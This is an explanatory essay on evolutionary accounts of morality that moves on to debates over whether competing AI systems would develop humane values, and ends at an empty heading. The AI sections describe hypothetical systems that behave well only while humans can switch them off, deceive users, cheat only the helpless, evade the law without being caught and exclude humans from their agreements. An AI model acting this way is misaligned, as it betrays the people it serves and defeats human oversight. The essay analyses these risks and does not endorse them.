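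Curry and colleagues tested the prediction on ethnographies, the descriptions that anthropologists write after living in a society. They used 60 societies from around the world, chosen to limit overlap in customs due to common ancestry or contact. From 603 sources they collected 3,460 paragraphs about ethics, norms and related subjects. Curry and Mullins read every paragraph and recorded whether it presented any of the seven behaviours as good or bad. A third person, who did not know the hypothesis, then coded the 1,426 paragraphs they had found relevant. The two sets of codes matched on 87 per cent of decisions, and the three coders discussed the rest until they agreed.

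| Problem | Behaviour that solves it | Paragraphs approving of it | Societies, out of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing on genes shared with relatives | Helping family | 214 | 47 |
| Acting together for mutual benefit | Helping one's group | 127 | 44 |
| Exchange in which someone could cheat | Returning favours and injuries | 151 | 43 |
| Conflict that a show of strength can settle | Bravery | 101 | 32 |
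| Conflict that giving way can settle | Respect for superiors | 133 | 35 |
| Conflict over something people can divide | Dividing it fairly | 17 | 9 |
| Conflict over something a person already holds | Respecting property | 218 | 54 |

Of 962 judgments in the texts, 961 were favourable. The exception came from Chuuk, in Micronesia, where an ethnographer reported that people admired open theft because it showed that the thief was not afraid of the owner. Seven other paragraphs about Chuuk reported approval of respecting property.

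The 51 societies not counted as valuing fairness did not necessarily disapprove of it. Ethnographers may not have mentioned it, and the coders counted only cases in which people divided something they might otherwise have fought over, not general praise for sharing. Societies with more text in the archive also tended to show more of the seven values.

Curry has since found the same pattern by other methods. In a questionnaire study, people's moral views varied along seven separate dimensions, as the theory predicts. *Moral universals* (Alfano, Cheong and Curry, 2024) used software to search ethnographies of 256 societies for words associated with each value, and again found most of the seven in most societies.

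The coding rules made a favourable score easy to get, because a mere mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" counted as approval. But if some society generally despised courage or loyalty to relatives, a search this wide would probably have found some sign of it.

### Who benefits from the virtues

The study's instructions to coders show that its result reveals little about outsiders. Approval of favouring group members or going to war to defend the group counted as approval of helping the group, and avenging a dead relative counted as helping family. Respecting property meant not stealing "from your group at least". Curry and colleagues also noticed that societies differed in who could own what, and that in some of them people owned each other. Returning a neighbour's runaway slave would therefore have counted as respecting property.

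People brought up like Darwin's hive-bees could therefore have scored well on most of the list. *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies* (Fessler, Barrett and colleagues, 2015) looked more directly at how far moral concern extends. It found that people tended to condemn a wrong less severely if it had happened long ago or far away, or if an important local person had said it was acceptable.

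Curry's theory addresses the case of the loyal robbers by predicting that people will condemn cooperation when it defeats some larger form of cooperation. A gang that robs a bank damages arrangements that serve far more people than the gang. This principle protects outsiders who have something to offer a larger arrangement, but not Hume's creatures, because the strong gain nothing by cooperating with them.

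In a comment published with the study, the psychologist Paul Bloom objected that hitting a stranger in the face is a basic moral wrong everywhere, and perhaps closer to the core of morality than bravery or property. Curry and colleagues replied that harm has no fixed moral value. People condemn it when it breaks up cooperation, approve of it as punishment or self-defence, and regard it as neutral in some zero-sum contests, including some conflicts between groups. The philosopher David Wong asked what place the theory gives to the freedom to live as one thinks best. Curry and colleagues answered that freedom, including freedom from other people's cooperative schemes, may be part of a fulfilling life, but that only cooperative goals are moral.

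These answers are consistent. But if competition favours morality only because "moral" means "cooperative", we still have to ask whether competition favours humane values, which the theory does not count among morality's foundations.

### Several solutions to one problem

People who agree on a problem may still solve it in different ways. Maddamsetti and Bower-Bir (2018), in *Parallels and promising directions in the study of genetic, cultural, and moral evolution*, imagine two rivers where families upstream can cut off the water to those below. People on one river keep the water flowing by giving their upstream neighbours presents, and people on the other do it by threatening them with violence. Both customs work, and parents on both rivers scold children who don't follow the local one. After a few generations, people have forgotten why the custom began and regard generosity or fierceness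 as a virtue in itself. Someone who cares only about the water supply has no reason to prefer either river, but most people would rather live on the first.

The seven values can also conflict. Curry and colleagues found 18 such conflicts, half of them between helping family and helping the group. In an old example that Wong gives, Confucius held that a son should not report his father for stealing a sheep, while the later Confucian Xunzi held that a son should follow what is right rather than his father. The theory implies that people will favour whichever option supports the larger form of cooperation, but there may be no agreed way to measure which is larger. Wong doubts that every such conflict has a single correct answer.

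The psychologists Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban, also commenting on the study, argued that people often don't choose the more cooperative outcome. Most people think it's wrong to kill one person to save five. Hindus who refuse to kill cows may go hungry as a result. In one experiment, a player who had done three times as much work as a partner thought it was fairer to divide the earnings in proportion to work, while the partner thought an equal split was fairer.

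Curry and colleagues accept that morals can be self-serving and sometimes destructive. They say that evolved strategies are rules of thumb that sometimes fail, and suggest that people may protect cows because they see cows as family or as symbols of the group. These explanations could be true, but if almost any rule can count as a form of cooperation or a by-product of it, it is hard to say what evidence would count against the theory.

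### Better and worse ways to cooperate

Some philosophers connect morality with cooperation but allow that a whole society can be wrong about morality. Philip Kitcher's *The Ethical Project* (2011) describes ethics as a technology that people have been developing for tens of thousands of years. In Kitcher's account, our ancestors could care about what others in their small groups wanted, but not reliably, and their failures led to quarrels that took a lot of time to settle. Rules made such failures less common. Kitcher counts a change in the rules as progress if it makes them better at preventing these failures. He does not think that people were discovering existing moral facts.

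A rule that keeps the peace between neighbours doesn't necessarily protect strangers. Kitcher proposes that people today settle moral questions through a discussion that takes everyone's wishes into account, with each participant trying to understand the others. This proposal is much closer to humane values than Curry's list is. But Kitcher is recommending a way to continue developing morality, and doesn't predict that competition will bring it about.

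Sterelny and Fraser (2017), in *Evolution and Moral Realism*, believe that there are moral facts and that these are facts about cooperation. They count a rule as a moral truth if it belongs to one of the best sets of norms available to a group, given its size and way of life. Such a set would produce large gains from cooperation and distribute them fairly enough that nearly everyone had reason to keep taking part. Whether a rule meets this test doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Punishment can sustain wasteful norms, and on this view those norms would be moral mistakes even if every member of the group believed in them.

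Sterelny and Fraser compare ordinary moral belief to ancient astronomy. People once used the stars to navigate and track the seasons while holding false beliefs about what the stars were. Similarly, people can learn which norms help them live together by noticing how their actions make others feel, or by watching how life goes for neighbours who follow different rules. Competition between groups may also remove norms that work badly. But powerful people influence moral opinion in their own favour, and anyone who questions a local norm may suffer for it. Sterelny and Fraser suspect that moral beliefs matched the facts better among fairly equal foragers than in the first states.

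They think "do not be cruel" is probably a moral truth, because most good sets of norms would include it. They also say we would probably feel differently about cruelty if people could cooperate only by widely supporting cruel punishments. When a reader suggested that some of the best sets of norms might permit cruelty, they conceded that such a set might include taking pleasure in the suffering of bullies and free riders. So on their view, the wrongness of cruelty depends on human psychology and what it takes for humans to cooperate.

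Their test might leave out people who can never work, as a made-up example shows. Ninety workers produce 900 units of food. They can give 5 units to each of ten people who cannot work, which leaves about 9.4 for each worker, or give them nothing and keep 10 each. If any worker might be unable to work next year, all of them have reason to share, because sharing removes the risk of getting nothing and the average is 9 units per person either way. But if the ten were born unable to work, and the workers know that this will never happen to them or their children, sharing gives the workers no such insurance. The ten also cannot threaten to stop cooperating. Unless some workers care about the ten, norms that abandon them could be just as stable as norms that support them.

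### Does the origin of a value matter?

Curry's study is about what people call good, and its result could be correct even if people were wrong about what is good. Parents who love their children tend to leave more descendants than parents who don't. This helps explain why most parents think they should look after their children, but it doesn't show whether they should.

The philosopher Sharon Street argued in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006) that origins can still give us reason for doubt. Her target is moral realism, the view that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks. The argument goes roughly like this:

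1. Natural selection has strongly influenced what people value.
2. If that influence had nothing to do with independent moral truths, it would be a great coincidence if our values matched them.
3. A realist could reply that selection favoured ancestors who recognised the truths. But biologists can explain why people came to value their children, or to return favours, by how such attitudes affected survival and reproduction, without mentioning moral truth.
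4. Realists therefore have to accept either an unlikely coincidence or a poor scientific explanation.

Street concludes that value depends on the attitudes of those who value things. Moral questions could still have right and wrong answers, because people can misunderstand what their own deepest values imply, but no moral truth would hold independently of what anyone valued.

Sterelny and Fraser answer the third step with a different account of moral facts, which they take to be facts about what makes cooperation work. On this account, recognising moral facts could help a person survive, just as recognising a predator could. Street anticipated such replies and asked how we know that these natural facts, and not others, are the moral ones. If we know it only by consulting our evolved values, the original doubt applies to that judgment too.

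Another realist, David Enoch, proposed in 2010 that survival is usually good. If so, selection would have pushed us towards some true values by favouring attitudes that promoted survival, without our ancestors having to detect any moral truth. That would explain the coincidence in the second step, though critics object that Enoch begins by assuming a moral truth. *Tracking the Moral Truth* argues instead that individuals could have evolved the ability to track moral truth even though selection itself does not track it. Similarly, selection presumably never favoured anyone for proving theorems about prime numbers, but it produced brains that can prove them.

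Street's first step is also open to question. *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science* presents empirical and theoretical reasons to doubt the evolutionary accounts of morality on which Street and the philosopher Richard Joyce rely. If moral beliefs owe more to culture and argument than to natural selection, Street's dilemma is somewhat weaker. But people who learned their values from a culture that had survived many wars might have similar doubts about those values.

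### When concern for outsiders grows and shrinks

Allen Buchanan, who criticised Gauthier's view of people who cannot contribute, later wrote *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), a book about how moral concern spreads, with the philosopher Russell Powell. They reject the idea that evolution made people permanently hostile to outsiders, and use the water flea as their model. Some species of water flea grow spines and a helmet only if they detect chemical traces of predators when young, because this armour slows them down and takes energy to grow.

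Hostility to outsiders also has disadvantages, such as lost trade. Buchanan and Powell therefore suggest that people evolved to develop it mainly when they see signs of danger, such as disease, violence or competition for scarce food. In safer conditions people can develop wider sympathies, but whether they do also depends on trade, literacy, free discussion and their ability to reason about their own norms. Buchanan and Powell call this wider concern a luxury good. They expect it to be common and lasting only where life is fairly secure, and to shrink when danger returns or when enough people believe that it has.

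Some of Buchanan and Powell's evidence comes from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and, if the other refuses, neither gets anything. People from societies with well-developed markets were much more likely to treat a stranger fairly. They also point out that mass movements against slavery and cruelty to animals arose in societies that had become unusually rich and secure. British abolitionists arranged lectures by former slaves and distributed drawings of the conditions on slave ships. Wealth cannot be the whole explanation, though, because Britain had expanded its slave trade while it was growing richer.

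The animal movement is especially hard to explain if morality is only cooperation, because animals cannot campaign for themselves or repay the people who help them. A defender of the view could answer that kindness to animals improves a person's reputation. Sterelny and Fraser argue that people want trustworthy partners, and that the surest way to seem good is often to be good. If kindness to animals spread this way, people's concern for animals might be sincere, but it would depend on other people admiring it.

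There is also evidence that concern can shrink. Buchanan and Powell cite research linking recessions to racism, and epidemics to harsh treatment of immigrants. A manual for teachers in Nazi Germany told them to teach the Golden Rule but to make clear that it applied only to "racial comrades". Propaganda compared Jews to rats and bacteria, which presented them as both a threat and less than human. Buchanan and Powell see this propaganda as an unintended tribute to earlier progress, because nobody would have needed to persuade people that the victims were not human if most had felt they owed nothing to other human beings.

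*National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world*, a 2021 study, fits less well with a simple version of Buchanan and Powell's theory. It found that people favoured their compatriots to a similar degree across countries, whereas that version might lead us to expect more favouritism in poorer and more dangerous ones. But Buchanan and Powell say that favouring one's own group varies less than hostility to others, so the result is a problem mainly for anyone who expects security to make people impartial. The study also suggests that culture and environment may influence how willing people are to cooperate with strangers in general.

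The role of false belief makes the theory harder to test. If a rich, safe country turns against a minority, Buchanan and Powell can say that its people wrongly believed they were in danger. To check this, researchers would have to measure how threatened people felt before their attitudes changed. In reply to a similar worry, Buchanan and Powell say that a theory need not be refutable by a single observation and should be judged by how much it explains. This standard is reasonable for a broad theory of history, but it leaves us with little idea of how much security is enough, or how quickly concern would shrink without it.

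### What "humane" means on each view

Imagine a group that cooperates well and lets a sick man die because he has no relatives and will never work again. Nobody else fears the same fate, and everyone who contributes to the group approves.

For Curry, concern for the man would be moral if it served some form of cooperation, such as loyalty to fellow members. If it served none, a humane person might still pity him, but Curry would have no reason to call the group immoral. On this view, "humane" would describe some cooperative values and some feelings that lie outside morality. Kitcher could say that the group has failed to respond to what the man wants, and that ethics exists to correct such failures. Being humane would then be part of fulfilling the purpose of ethics well.

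Sterelny and Fraser would have to compare the group's norms with the alternatives. If caring for such people made cooperation more stable or productive, perhaps because people who are callous towards one member become callous towards others, the group would be mistaken about a moral fact. Otherwise, a humane rule might be no truer than the group's own.

On Street's view, whether the group should have saved him depends on what its members' values imply when thought through. Outsiders with humane values can consistently condemn the group, but they cannot appeal to a truth that holds regardless of what anyone values. Realists like Enoch can say that letting him die was wrong even if nobody would come to care, however long they reflected.

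Buchanan and Powell's theory is compatible with several of these views, because it is about when people become more humane rather than what makes it right to be so. It suggests the man would have had a better chance in a year when food was plentiful and nobody feared catching his disease.

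## The dispute over competing AI systems

If Curry is right that moral values are ways of cooperating, AI systems that gain by cooperating with each other may develop something like human morality, even if nobody builds it in. The AI researcher Beren Millidge defended a qualified version of this idea in *When Does Competition Lead to Recognisable Values?*, a talk at a workshop in San Diego in December 2025. Readers of the transcript on the online forum LessWrong raised several objections, and Millidge accepted some of them.

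### From competition to values

Millidge contrasts two futures. In "AI monotheism", one system improves itself so quickly that it takes control of everything, and its values determine what happens next. In "AI polytheism", many systems compete and trade for a long time. The talk is mostly about AI polytheism, where Alexander's fear applies directly. AI systems can copy themselves, so their numbers could grow until resources run short, and a system that spent anything on human welfare would lose ground to one that did not.

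Millidge replies that plankton already live under this kind of pressure. They compete for sunlight in an ocean that is much the same everywhere, yet there are a great many kinds, and no single super-plankton has replaced the others. An organism that uses energy for one ability has less for another, and when one species becomes common, others gain by specialising against it. But Millidge concedes that plankton presumably have no values, so the example shows only that fierce competition need not make everything alike.

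The case for values rests on human history. It goes roughly as follows:

1. Competition rewards cooperation, because a group that works together can beat individuals who fight alone.
2. Cooperation gives people opportunities to cheat, so a lasting group needs ways to catch and punish cheats.
3. Nobody can work out in every case whether cheating would pay. People instead follow general rules, such as not stealing or killing, which usually turn out well.
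4. Drives such as affection and anger support these rules. Societies teach the rules to their children and refine them into ideas such as justice and honour, which people then value.
5. Other agents that compete under similar conditions would probably develop similar values.

Millidge points out that many animals show something like friendship, play and anger, and that cooperation has evolved independently many times. In Millidge's account, even envy is useful, because it makes people resist anyone who is becoming too powerful. Millidge therefore disagrees with Alexander, who counted spare resources among the things that protect human values. Millidge thinks that without selection pressure, values drift at random, mostly towards things we would not want.

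Millidge also cites liberalism, which lets people who disagree work together. He says this helped liberal societies outcompete most others in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. That may be true, but several of those societies also ran colonial empires. Their success is evidence that tolerance among members can make a group stronger, but it gives little reason to expect the group to extend that tolerance to everyone in its power.

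### Six conditions, and whether AI systems meet them

Millidge names six conditions for competition to produce such values, and he doubts that AI systems will meet all of them.

Agents must have roughly equal power, so that they can join forces against a bully. AI systems might differ in ability far more than people do. But as Millidge says, the most powerful system can still be weaker than all the others combined. If the leader has a strength of 10 and five rivals have 4 each, the leader can defeat any one of them but not three at once. In a later essay, *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), Millidge compares this to multiplayer strategy games, in which players who see someone pulling ahead form an alliance to stop them.

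By Millidge's rule, the leader could escape this only if it doubled its abilities in much less time than its lead over its closest rival. With a lead of six months, a system that doubles its abilities every week could do so about 26 times before the rival reached the point where the leader had started. But if each improvement requires training a new model for three to six months, as Millidge says was common when he wrote, the leader would get through only one or two rounds. So he leans, without much confidence, towards a future with many AI systems. Humans would still not be equal to these systems. In the example, a human population with a strength of 0.01 would make no difference to any alliance.

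Cooperation also requires gains from trade. People want many different things, so they can usually find something to exchange. An AI system that cared only about paper clips would have less to offer one that cared only about staples. A commenter on the transcript noted that even these two could gain by merging. If the paper-clip system had 99 per cent of the bargaining power, they could form a single system that weighted paper clips at 99 per cent and staples at 1 per cent, and both might do better than by fighting. This counts against Millidge's hope that a merged "super-mind" would need widely appealing values to attract members, because the two systems would be cooperating fully without either caring about anything humane.

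Another condition is that agents can deceive each other. People value honesty and get angry at cheats because cheating is possible. AI systems might be able to read each other's code and internal states, which would make lying very difficult. Millidge thinks this would be close to a utopia in one way, but that many human values would disappear because they would no longer serve a purpose.

To sustain cooperation, agents must remember how others behaved and expect to meet them again. AI systems could do this better than humans, since they need not forget or die. Cooperation can unravel when players know which round will be the last, because each has a reason to cheat in that round and then, expecting this, in the round before. Agents with no fixed lifespan avoid this problem. But a reputation has to belong to a particular agent, and Millidge also expects AI systems to copy themselves, merge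 and split. If a system makes a promise and then becomes part of another, it is unclear who should answer for breaking it.

Agents need good communication to negotiate, and here too AI systems may have the advantage. Millidge expects them to send each other their internal representations directly, whereas humans have to put everything into words. The faster AI systems talk to each other, though, the harder it becomes for humans to take part. Millidge suggests connecting human brains to the same network, which would require much better technology for reading and writing brain activity than exists today.

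The last condition is limited computation, because agents with unlimited computation would not need general rules. Suppose an agent has 100 chances to cheat. In 95 of them it would be caught and lose 10 each time, and in the other five it would gain 3 each time. An agent that never cheats gives up 15 in total. An agent that works out each case separately gains the 15 but uses up resources on 100 calculations, so the rule is better only if each calculation uses up more than 0.15. Once calculation takes less than that, the rule is no longer the better choice. Millidge accepts that very capable systems might then have no values in the philosopher's sense and would instead keep calculating when to betray their partners, although they might always decide not to.

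This matters most to the weak, because the five cases in which cheating benefits the agent will often involve victims who cannot retaliate or whom nobody would believe. A general rule against cheating protects them because the agent cannot easily tell them apart from everyone else. An agent that could might deal honestly with every strong partner and cheat only the helpless.

AI systems could therefore fail Millidge's conditions in two ways. Large gaps in power or opposed goals would make cooperation less likely. The ability to read each other's minds and calculate with little effort might make cooperation more reliable than it has ever been among humans, while removing Millidge's reasons for expecting humane values to accompany it.

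### Friendship and friendly behaviour

A LessWrong commenter objected that Millidge conflates two distinctions. The first is between caring about a friend for the friend's own sake and being friendly to serve some other goal. The second is between following a habit that proved useful in the past and working out from scratch what is useful now. Millidge's rules of thumb explain the habit, but someone can follow a useful habit of friendliness without caring about the friend.

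The commenter thinks that habits of this kind are easy to drop. As a child, the commenter learned to ask a parent for a lift, and stopped almost at once when this no longer helped. People who have walked the same way for decades change their gait as soon as they put on high heels. Everybody revises such habits all the time, and it takes no great intelligence. So if cooperation stopped benefiting them, agents who calculated every case would betray their allies immediately, and those who cooperated from habit would do so slightly later, when they thought of it. The commenter doesn't regard either as a real friend.

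Suppose two agents in a repeated prisoner's dilemma have cooperated for years while each could punish the other, and then one loses the power to retaliate. The other will go on cooperating if it is a friend, but has no reason to if it cooperated only to avoid punishment. An observer could not have told which was the case before the change. This is a serious problem for humans dealing with AI systems that are still becoming more capable, because a system's good behaviour while people can still switch it off is weak evidence of how it would behave afterwards.

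Millidge's account could still explain why humans have real friends. Natural selection could not equip our ancestors to calculate the value of each relationship, so it gave them feelings that continue when a friend stops being useful. Gintis similarly thought that people absorb some harmful norms because they cannot easily pick out only the useful ones. A sufficiently capable AI system might be able to do this. The commenter argues that a system past a certain level of competence would not need curiosity, play or anger either, since it could work out when to explore and when to punish.

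The values that training gives a system from the start might be as durable as the ones evolution gave us. The commenter agrees with Millidge that it is much easier to make present-day language models generally nice than a future system that learns more like a brain. But that niceness comes from the people who trained the model, not from competition among AI systems, which may or may not preserve it.

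The same commenter also objects that a useful trait can still lose to a more useful one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, criticised the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber for suggesting that an AI designed to find better ways of compressing its sensory data would take up science and art. Doing science would help it compress the data more than doing nothing, but it could do far better by setting up a device that sent out meaningless encrypted signals and then revealed the key, turning apparent noise into a string of zeros. Similarly, affection may beat constant fighting and still lose to something no human has been able to try. The commenter's own candidate is an AI system that uses every new computer chip to run another copy of itself, and so has no need to make friends with strangers.

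### Cooperation without people

Even if AI systems did develop lasting affection for each other, humans might not benefit. Another commenter, who liked much of the talk, could imagine an economy of machines with their own versions of trust, coalitions and play, but saw no good reason to be confident that these would include humans, or even machines that have experiences. The commenter compared such machines to corporations, which already have reputations and keep agreements. The commenter was glad that corporations do this, because it helps people coordinate, but did not care about them for their own sake and thought a world containing only corporations would be dead.

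This objection contains two separate worries. The first is that machines might exclude people, as the members of Mills's racial contract excluded everyone outside it. The second is that the machines might have no experiences, in which case an economy where they treat each other perfectly would be no better for anyone than an empty planet. If they do have experiences, their lives could matter a great deal, and a future that went badly for humans might still contain much of value. Millidge's argument is the same in either case because it concerns how agents behave.

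A different reader doubted that the values would be recognisable at all. Evolution could have given another tool-using omnivore social instincts as unlike ours as a crab's leg is unlike a mouse's. Both legs are good for walking, so we can't infer much about a feature's form from its function. Someone else replied that affection comes in degrees, from merely associating a companion with food to seeking out the companion's company, feeling better for it and trying to help. Competition might reliably produce the first without coming close to the second.

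When one reader argued that no natural force, including competition, systematically produces goodness, Millidge mostly agreed. He answered that competition can produce goodness, and did in human evolution, but that this depends on the circumstances. He still thought that cooperation in general might be a common outcome, but added that it "doesn't have to involve humans" and need not lead to values we would think of as good. He thus gave up the inference from cooperation to humane values. His remaining claim is that competition sometimes produces both, and the six conditions are a first attempt to say when.

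Another reader asked whether competition had produced goodness only among humans of similar power, and pointed to what humans have done to other animals. Over the past few centuries, people have become much better at cooperating with each other, which lets them raise and kill far more animals. A related comment was that, to a wild animal that wanders into a town, the people who respond seem to act as a single organism. If AI systems coordinate well enough, humans might be in the same position, and it would then make little difference whether there were a thousand systems or one.

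### How the usual safeguards could fail

Two years before Millidge's talk, Dan Hendrycks reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He expects companies and armed forces to adopt whichever AI systems work best, and to copy the designs of more successful rivals. One company might tell its systems never to break the law, while another tells them not to get caught breaking it. The second company's systems have more options, so they will usually perform better and spread. Hendrycks concludes that the most influential systems will probably be selfish, meaning that they have no motivation to cooperate with humans. Some developers may build altruistic systems, but he expects selfish ones to outcompete them.

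He also expects this to happen fast. Evolution depends on the number of generations, and an AI generation could last minutes. In the New Guinea estimate, a norm needed 24 generations, or 600 years, to spread. With a new AI generation every hour, 24 generations would take one day.

Hendrycks acknowledges that evolution sometimes favours cooperation, and gives ants as an example. He therefore considers the mechanisms that make humans altruistic, including reciprocity, reputation, kinship and group selection, and argues that they might fail with AI or even lead AI systems to act against humans. The models in earlier sections show how each mechanism could do so.

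Reciprocity protects people who have something to give or withhold. AI systems now depend on humans for chips, electricity and repairs, but as machines take over this work, humans will have less to withhold. Trade can benefit both sides even when one of them is better at everything, because the stronger side gains by concentrating on what it does best, but the weaker side may gain very little. If a machine can do an hour of someone's work with a penny's worth of electricity, nobody needs to pay that person more than a penny for it. Reciprocity among AI systems would continue, and could give them a reason to divide up what humans own.

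Reputation protects a victim only if observers care how that victim is treated. A merchant who pays his debts on time can beat his donkey without losing customers. AI systems might likewise judge each other only by how they treat other AI systems, not by how they treat humans. Reputation could even work against humans if AI systems saw one that shared resources with people as a wasteful or disloyal partner. As in Boyd and Richerson's model, they could then punish it for being kind.

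Kin selection depends on how closely related the helper and the recipient are. Human siblings have a relatedness of one half, so a gene for helping a sibling spreads only if the sibling's benefit is more than twice the helper's loss. Two exact copies of an AI system have a relatedness of one. If copies compete as a family for computing power, selection could favour almost unlimited sacrifice for one another but none for humans, to whom they are unrelated in this sense. A large family of such copies would cooperate extremely well, rather like Darwin's hive-bees.

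Group selection favours whichever groups grow fastest, whether or not they include people. If a firm that requires human managers to approve every important decision grows by 10 per cent a year, and a fully automated rival that starts at the same size grows by 20 per cent, the rival will be about 2.4 times as large after ten years. For now, human managers may well make a firm stronger by catching mistakes or reassuring customers, and group selection protects their jobs for as long as they do.

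None of this establishes that AI systems will be selfish. Today people decide which systems to train, copy and switch off, so selection partly favours systems that people like, much as farmers bred gentler animals. Hendrycks answers that competition will press people to give up this control, and that a system can be popular because it is good at deceiving its users. The strength of this competitive pressure depends on law and public opinion as well as on the machines. Hendrycks thinks people can resist it through the motives they give AI systems, constraints on what the systems may do, and institutions that encourage cooperation.

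### The case for optimism

Some people think cooperation is the likely result and that humans can expect to share in it. *Attractor Basins, Pattern-Agency, and the Case for ASI Benevolence*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls cooperation "a convergent attractor in complex adaptive systems", meaning a state that many starting points lead to. On this view, an AI that destroys everything to make paper clips would be a rare malfunction.

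Cooperation is common among living things, but this doesn't help humans much, because cooperators can still harm outsiders, as wolves do when they hunt elk in packs. A stronger argument in the essay rests on the prediction that superintelligent systems descended from today's language models will have the deep structure of human values as part of what they are, not as a restriction added later. If so, competition would not have to create humane values, because the competitors would start with them. According to the essay, the real danger comes earlier, when people could use less capable AI to concentrate power in their own hands.

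Millidge makes a more modest version of this point. Language models learn abstract values such as kindness and fairness from a vast body of human writing, and they understand these values very well. Giving an AI a copy of the innate drives that evolution gave humans would be much harder, and probably less desirable, since many of those drives are selfish. But a system can understand a value without acting on it, as a con artist understands honesty. Millidge also says that even systems that start with friendly values could lose to systems that care only about reproducing. Their values could also change through contact with other systems, and he thinks almost any random change would take them further from what humans want.

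The essay gives two reasons to prefer many AI systems to one. The first is that if a single system takes control, its makers have to get its values right on the first attempt, whereas with many systems, people can learn from the mistakes in one and do better with the next. Millidge thinks this is how developers learned to manage language models, whose nature almost nobody had predicted. The second is that well-behaved systems can restrain the rest, provided that attack is not much easier than defence, much as societies survive despite having some criminals.

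Boyd and Richerson's result has mostly counted against the optimists, but here it supports them. If punishment can stabilise almost any norm, it can stabilise a norm of looking after humans. Suppose there are 1,000 AI systems, and each earns 0.01 from every system it trades with. Systems that follow the norm spend 5 on human welfare and refuse to trade with those that don't, so the others trade only among themselves.

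| Systems that follow the norm | Payoff for following it | Payoff for ignoring it |
|---|---|---|
| 900 | 4 | 1 |
| 750 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 600 | 1 | 4 |

Above 750, systems do better by following the norm even if they care nothing for humans, and below that they do better by ignoring it. This fits Millidge's advice to make as many systems as possible well aligned, because the early proportions could decide whether the population ends up following the norm. He adds that the systems need not all have the same values, as long as the values they share are decent for humans.

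The example also shows the weakness of this hope. Each system earns 5 if all 1,000 follow the norm and 10 if none do, so a separate population without the norm would grow faster, and it would not need to trade with the first. It is also unclear from the model who would notice if the systems slowly reduced what they spent on humans or agreed to stop. The sanction works only if systems continue to treat neglect of humans as an offence.

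### What an agreement would have to protect

If friendly systems are at a disadvantage, they might agree with their rivals to limit the competition. How much this could achieve depends on the kind of disadvantage. According to Schaeffer's (2025) notes, *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025*, Carlsmith distinguished two kinds of "alignment tax", or disadvantage of having an AI system with good values. The first is that such a system may be slower or more expensive to develop and run. The second is that the values themselves may be a handicap, for example if they rule out certain actions whatever the benefit.

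An agreement can deal with the first tax fairly easily, at least in principle. If every developer must run the same safety tests, none falls behind by running them, and all avoid an accident that might harm them too. Better technology may eventually make the tests cheap. It does not remove the second tax, and a system without scruples has no reason to join an agreement unless the others can penalize it for staying out. So Carlsmith's question would remain even if people knew how to give AI systems whatever values they chose.

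The size of the handicap matters a good deal. Suppose two AI systems start equal. One puts all its output into growth and doubles in size each period. The other spends a fixed share of its output on people and grows with the rest.

| Share spent on people | Friendly system's part of the total after 20 periods | After 100 periods |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 47% | 38% |
| 10% | 26% | 0.6% |

By then, the locust-like system has grown by a factor of about a million in the first case and 10<sup>30</sup> in the second. Growth must eventually stop because the matter and energy within reach are limited. A friendly system that spends 1 per cent on people could still hold a large part of the total when growth stops, and 1 per cent of that share would be enough to make every human alive today very rich. It could also postpone most of its help until then, although this would do nothing for the people who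 needed help in the meantime.

After growth stops, the outcome depends on whether the friendly system can keep what it has. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk put the chance that defence has the advantage in space at about 80 per cent, and estimated that doing nothing about locusts might therefore lose about a fifth of the future's value. These figures are one person's guesses, and there have been no wars in space to test them against. The commenter thought serious precautions would be necessary if attackers had the advantage, or if nobody yet knew which side did.

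An agreement between AI systems would not automatically protect humans. Millidge suggests that rival systems might avoid endless conflict by sharing the universe in proportion to their power. Such a deal could be stable and efficient, and peaceful for everyone in it. Humans with a billionth of the power would get at most a billionth of the resources. That might still be plenty, given how much there is to share, but humans would get nothing if the AI systems saw no need to include them.

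To protect humane values, the agreement would have to provide for those who could not bargain for themselves, and the stronger parties would have to keep to it even when they no longer benefited. People are in the best position to ask for such terms while AI systems still need chips and power stations that people control. After that, the terms would hold only if the systems honoured them voluntarily or an authority was strong enough to compel them, and an authority that powerful would bring back the danger of lock-in.

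## What experiments with populations of AI agents show

Researchers can already put today's language models in groups, let them play games or trade, and replace the less successful ones with variations on the winners. Predictions about how advanced AI systems will treat each other or people, by contrast, mostly concern systems that nobody has built. An agent in these experiments is usually a copy of a language model with written instructions and some record of earlier events. Experimenters can add or remove several of the conditions that Millidge named, such as memory and the chance of meeting again. They usually measure how much the agents cooperate or how much they earn in total, and only occasionally how anyone else is affected.

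### Ten generations of a giving game

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) describes an early experiment of this kind, run with models that are now long out of date. Twelve agents started with 10 units each and met in pairs for 12 rounds. In each pair, one agent decided how much to give, and the other received twice that amount. No two agents met more than once, so an agent could benefit from giving only through its reputation. The giver could see what the recipient had last given, what the partner in that exchange had given before that, and so on for up to three steps. The agents would finish with an average of 30,720 units if everyone always gave everything, and 10 if nobody gave anything.

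After each game, the richer half of the agents survived, and six new agents wrote strategies after reading those of the survivors. Over ten generations, average wealth rose among copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell slightly among copies of GPT-4o and showed no reliable trend among copies of Gemini 1.5 Flash. Claude succeeded in only three of five runs. In those three, first-generation agents gave away an average of 50 to 54 per cent of what they had, compared with 44 and 47 per cent in the two failed runs, so a small difference at the start may have decided the outcome.

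When agents could also pay to destroy a recipient's wealth, groups of Claude agents did somewhat better. Groups of Gemini agents did much worse, because they punished in 14 per cent of encounters, compared with 0.06 per cent for Claude.

Vallinder and Hughes noticed that Claude's new agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, while GPT-4o's were often less generous. Some of the change in each model's agents may therefore have come from the way the model rewrites a strategy, rather than from selection for generosity or meanness. The experiment also had no outsiders, so the only effect cooperation could have was to make the agents richer.

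### Newer models and larger groups

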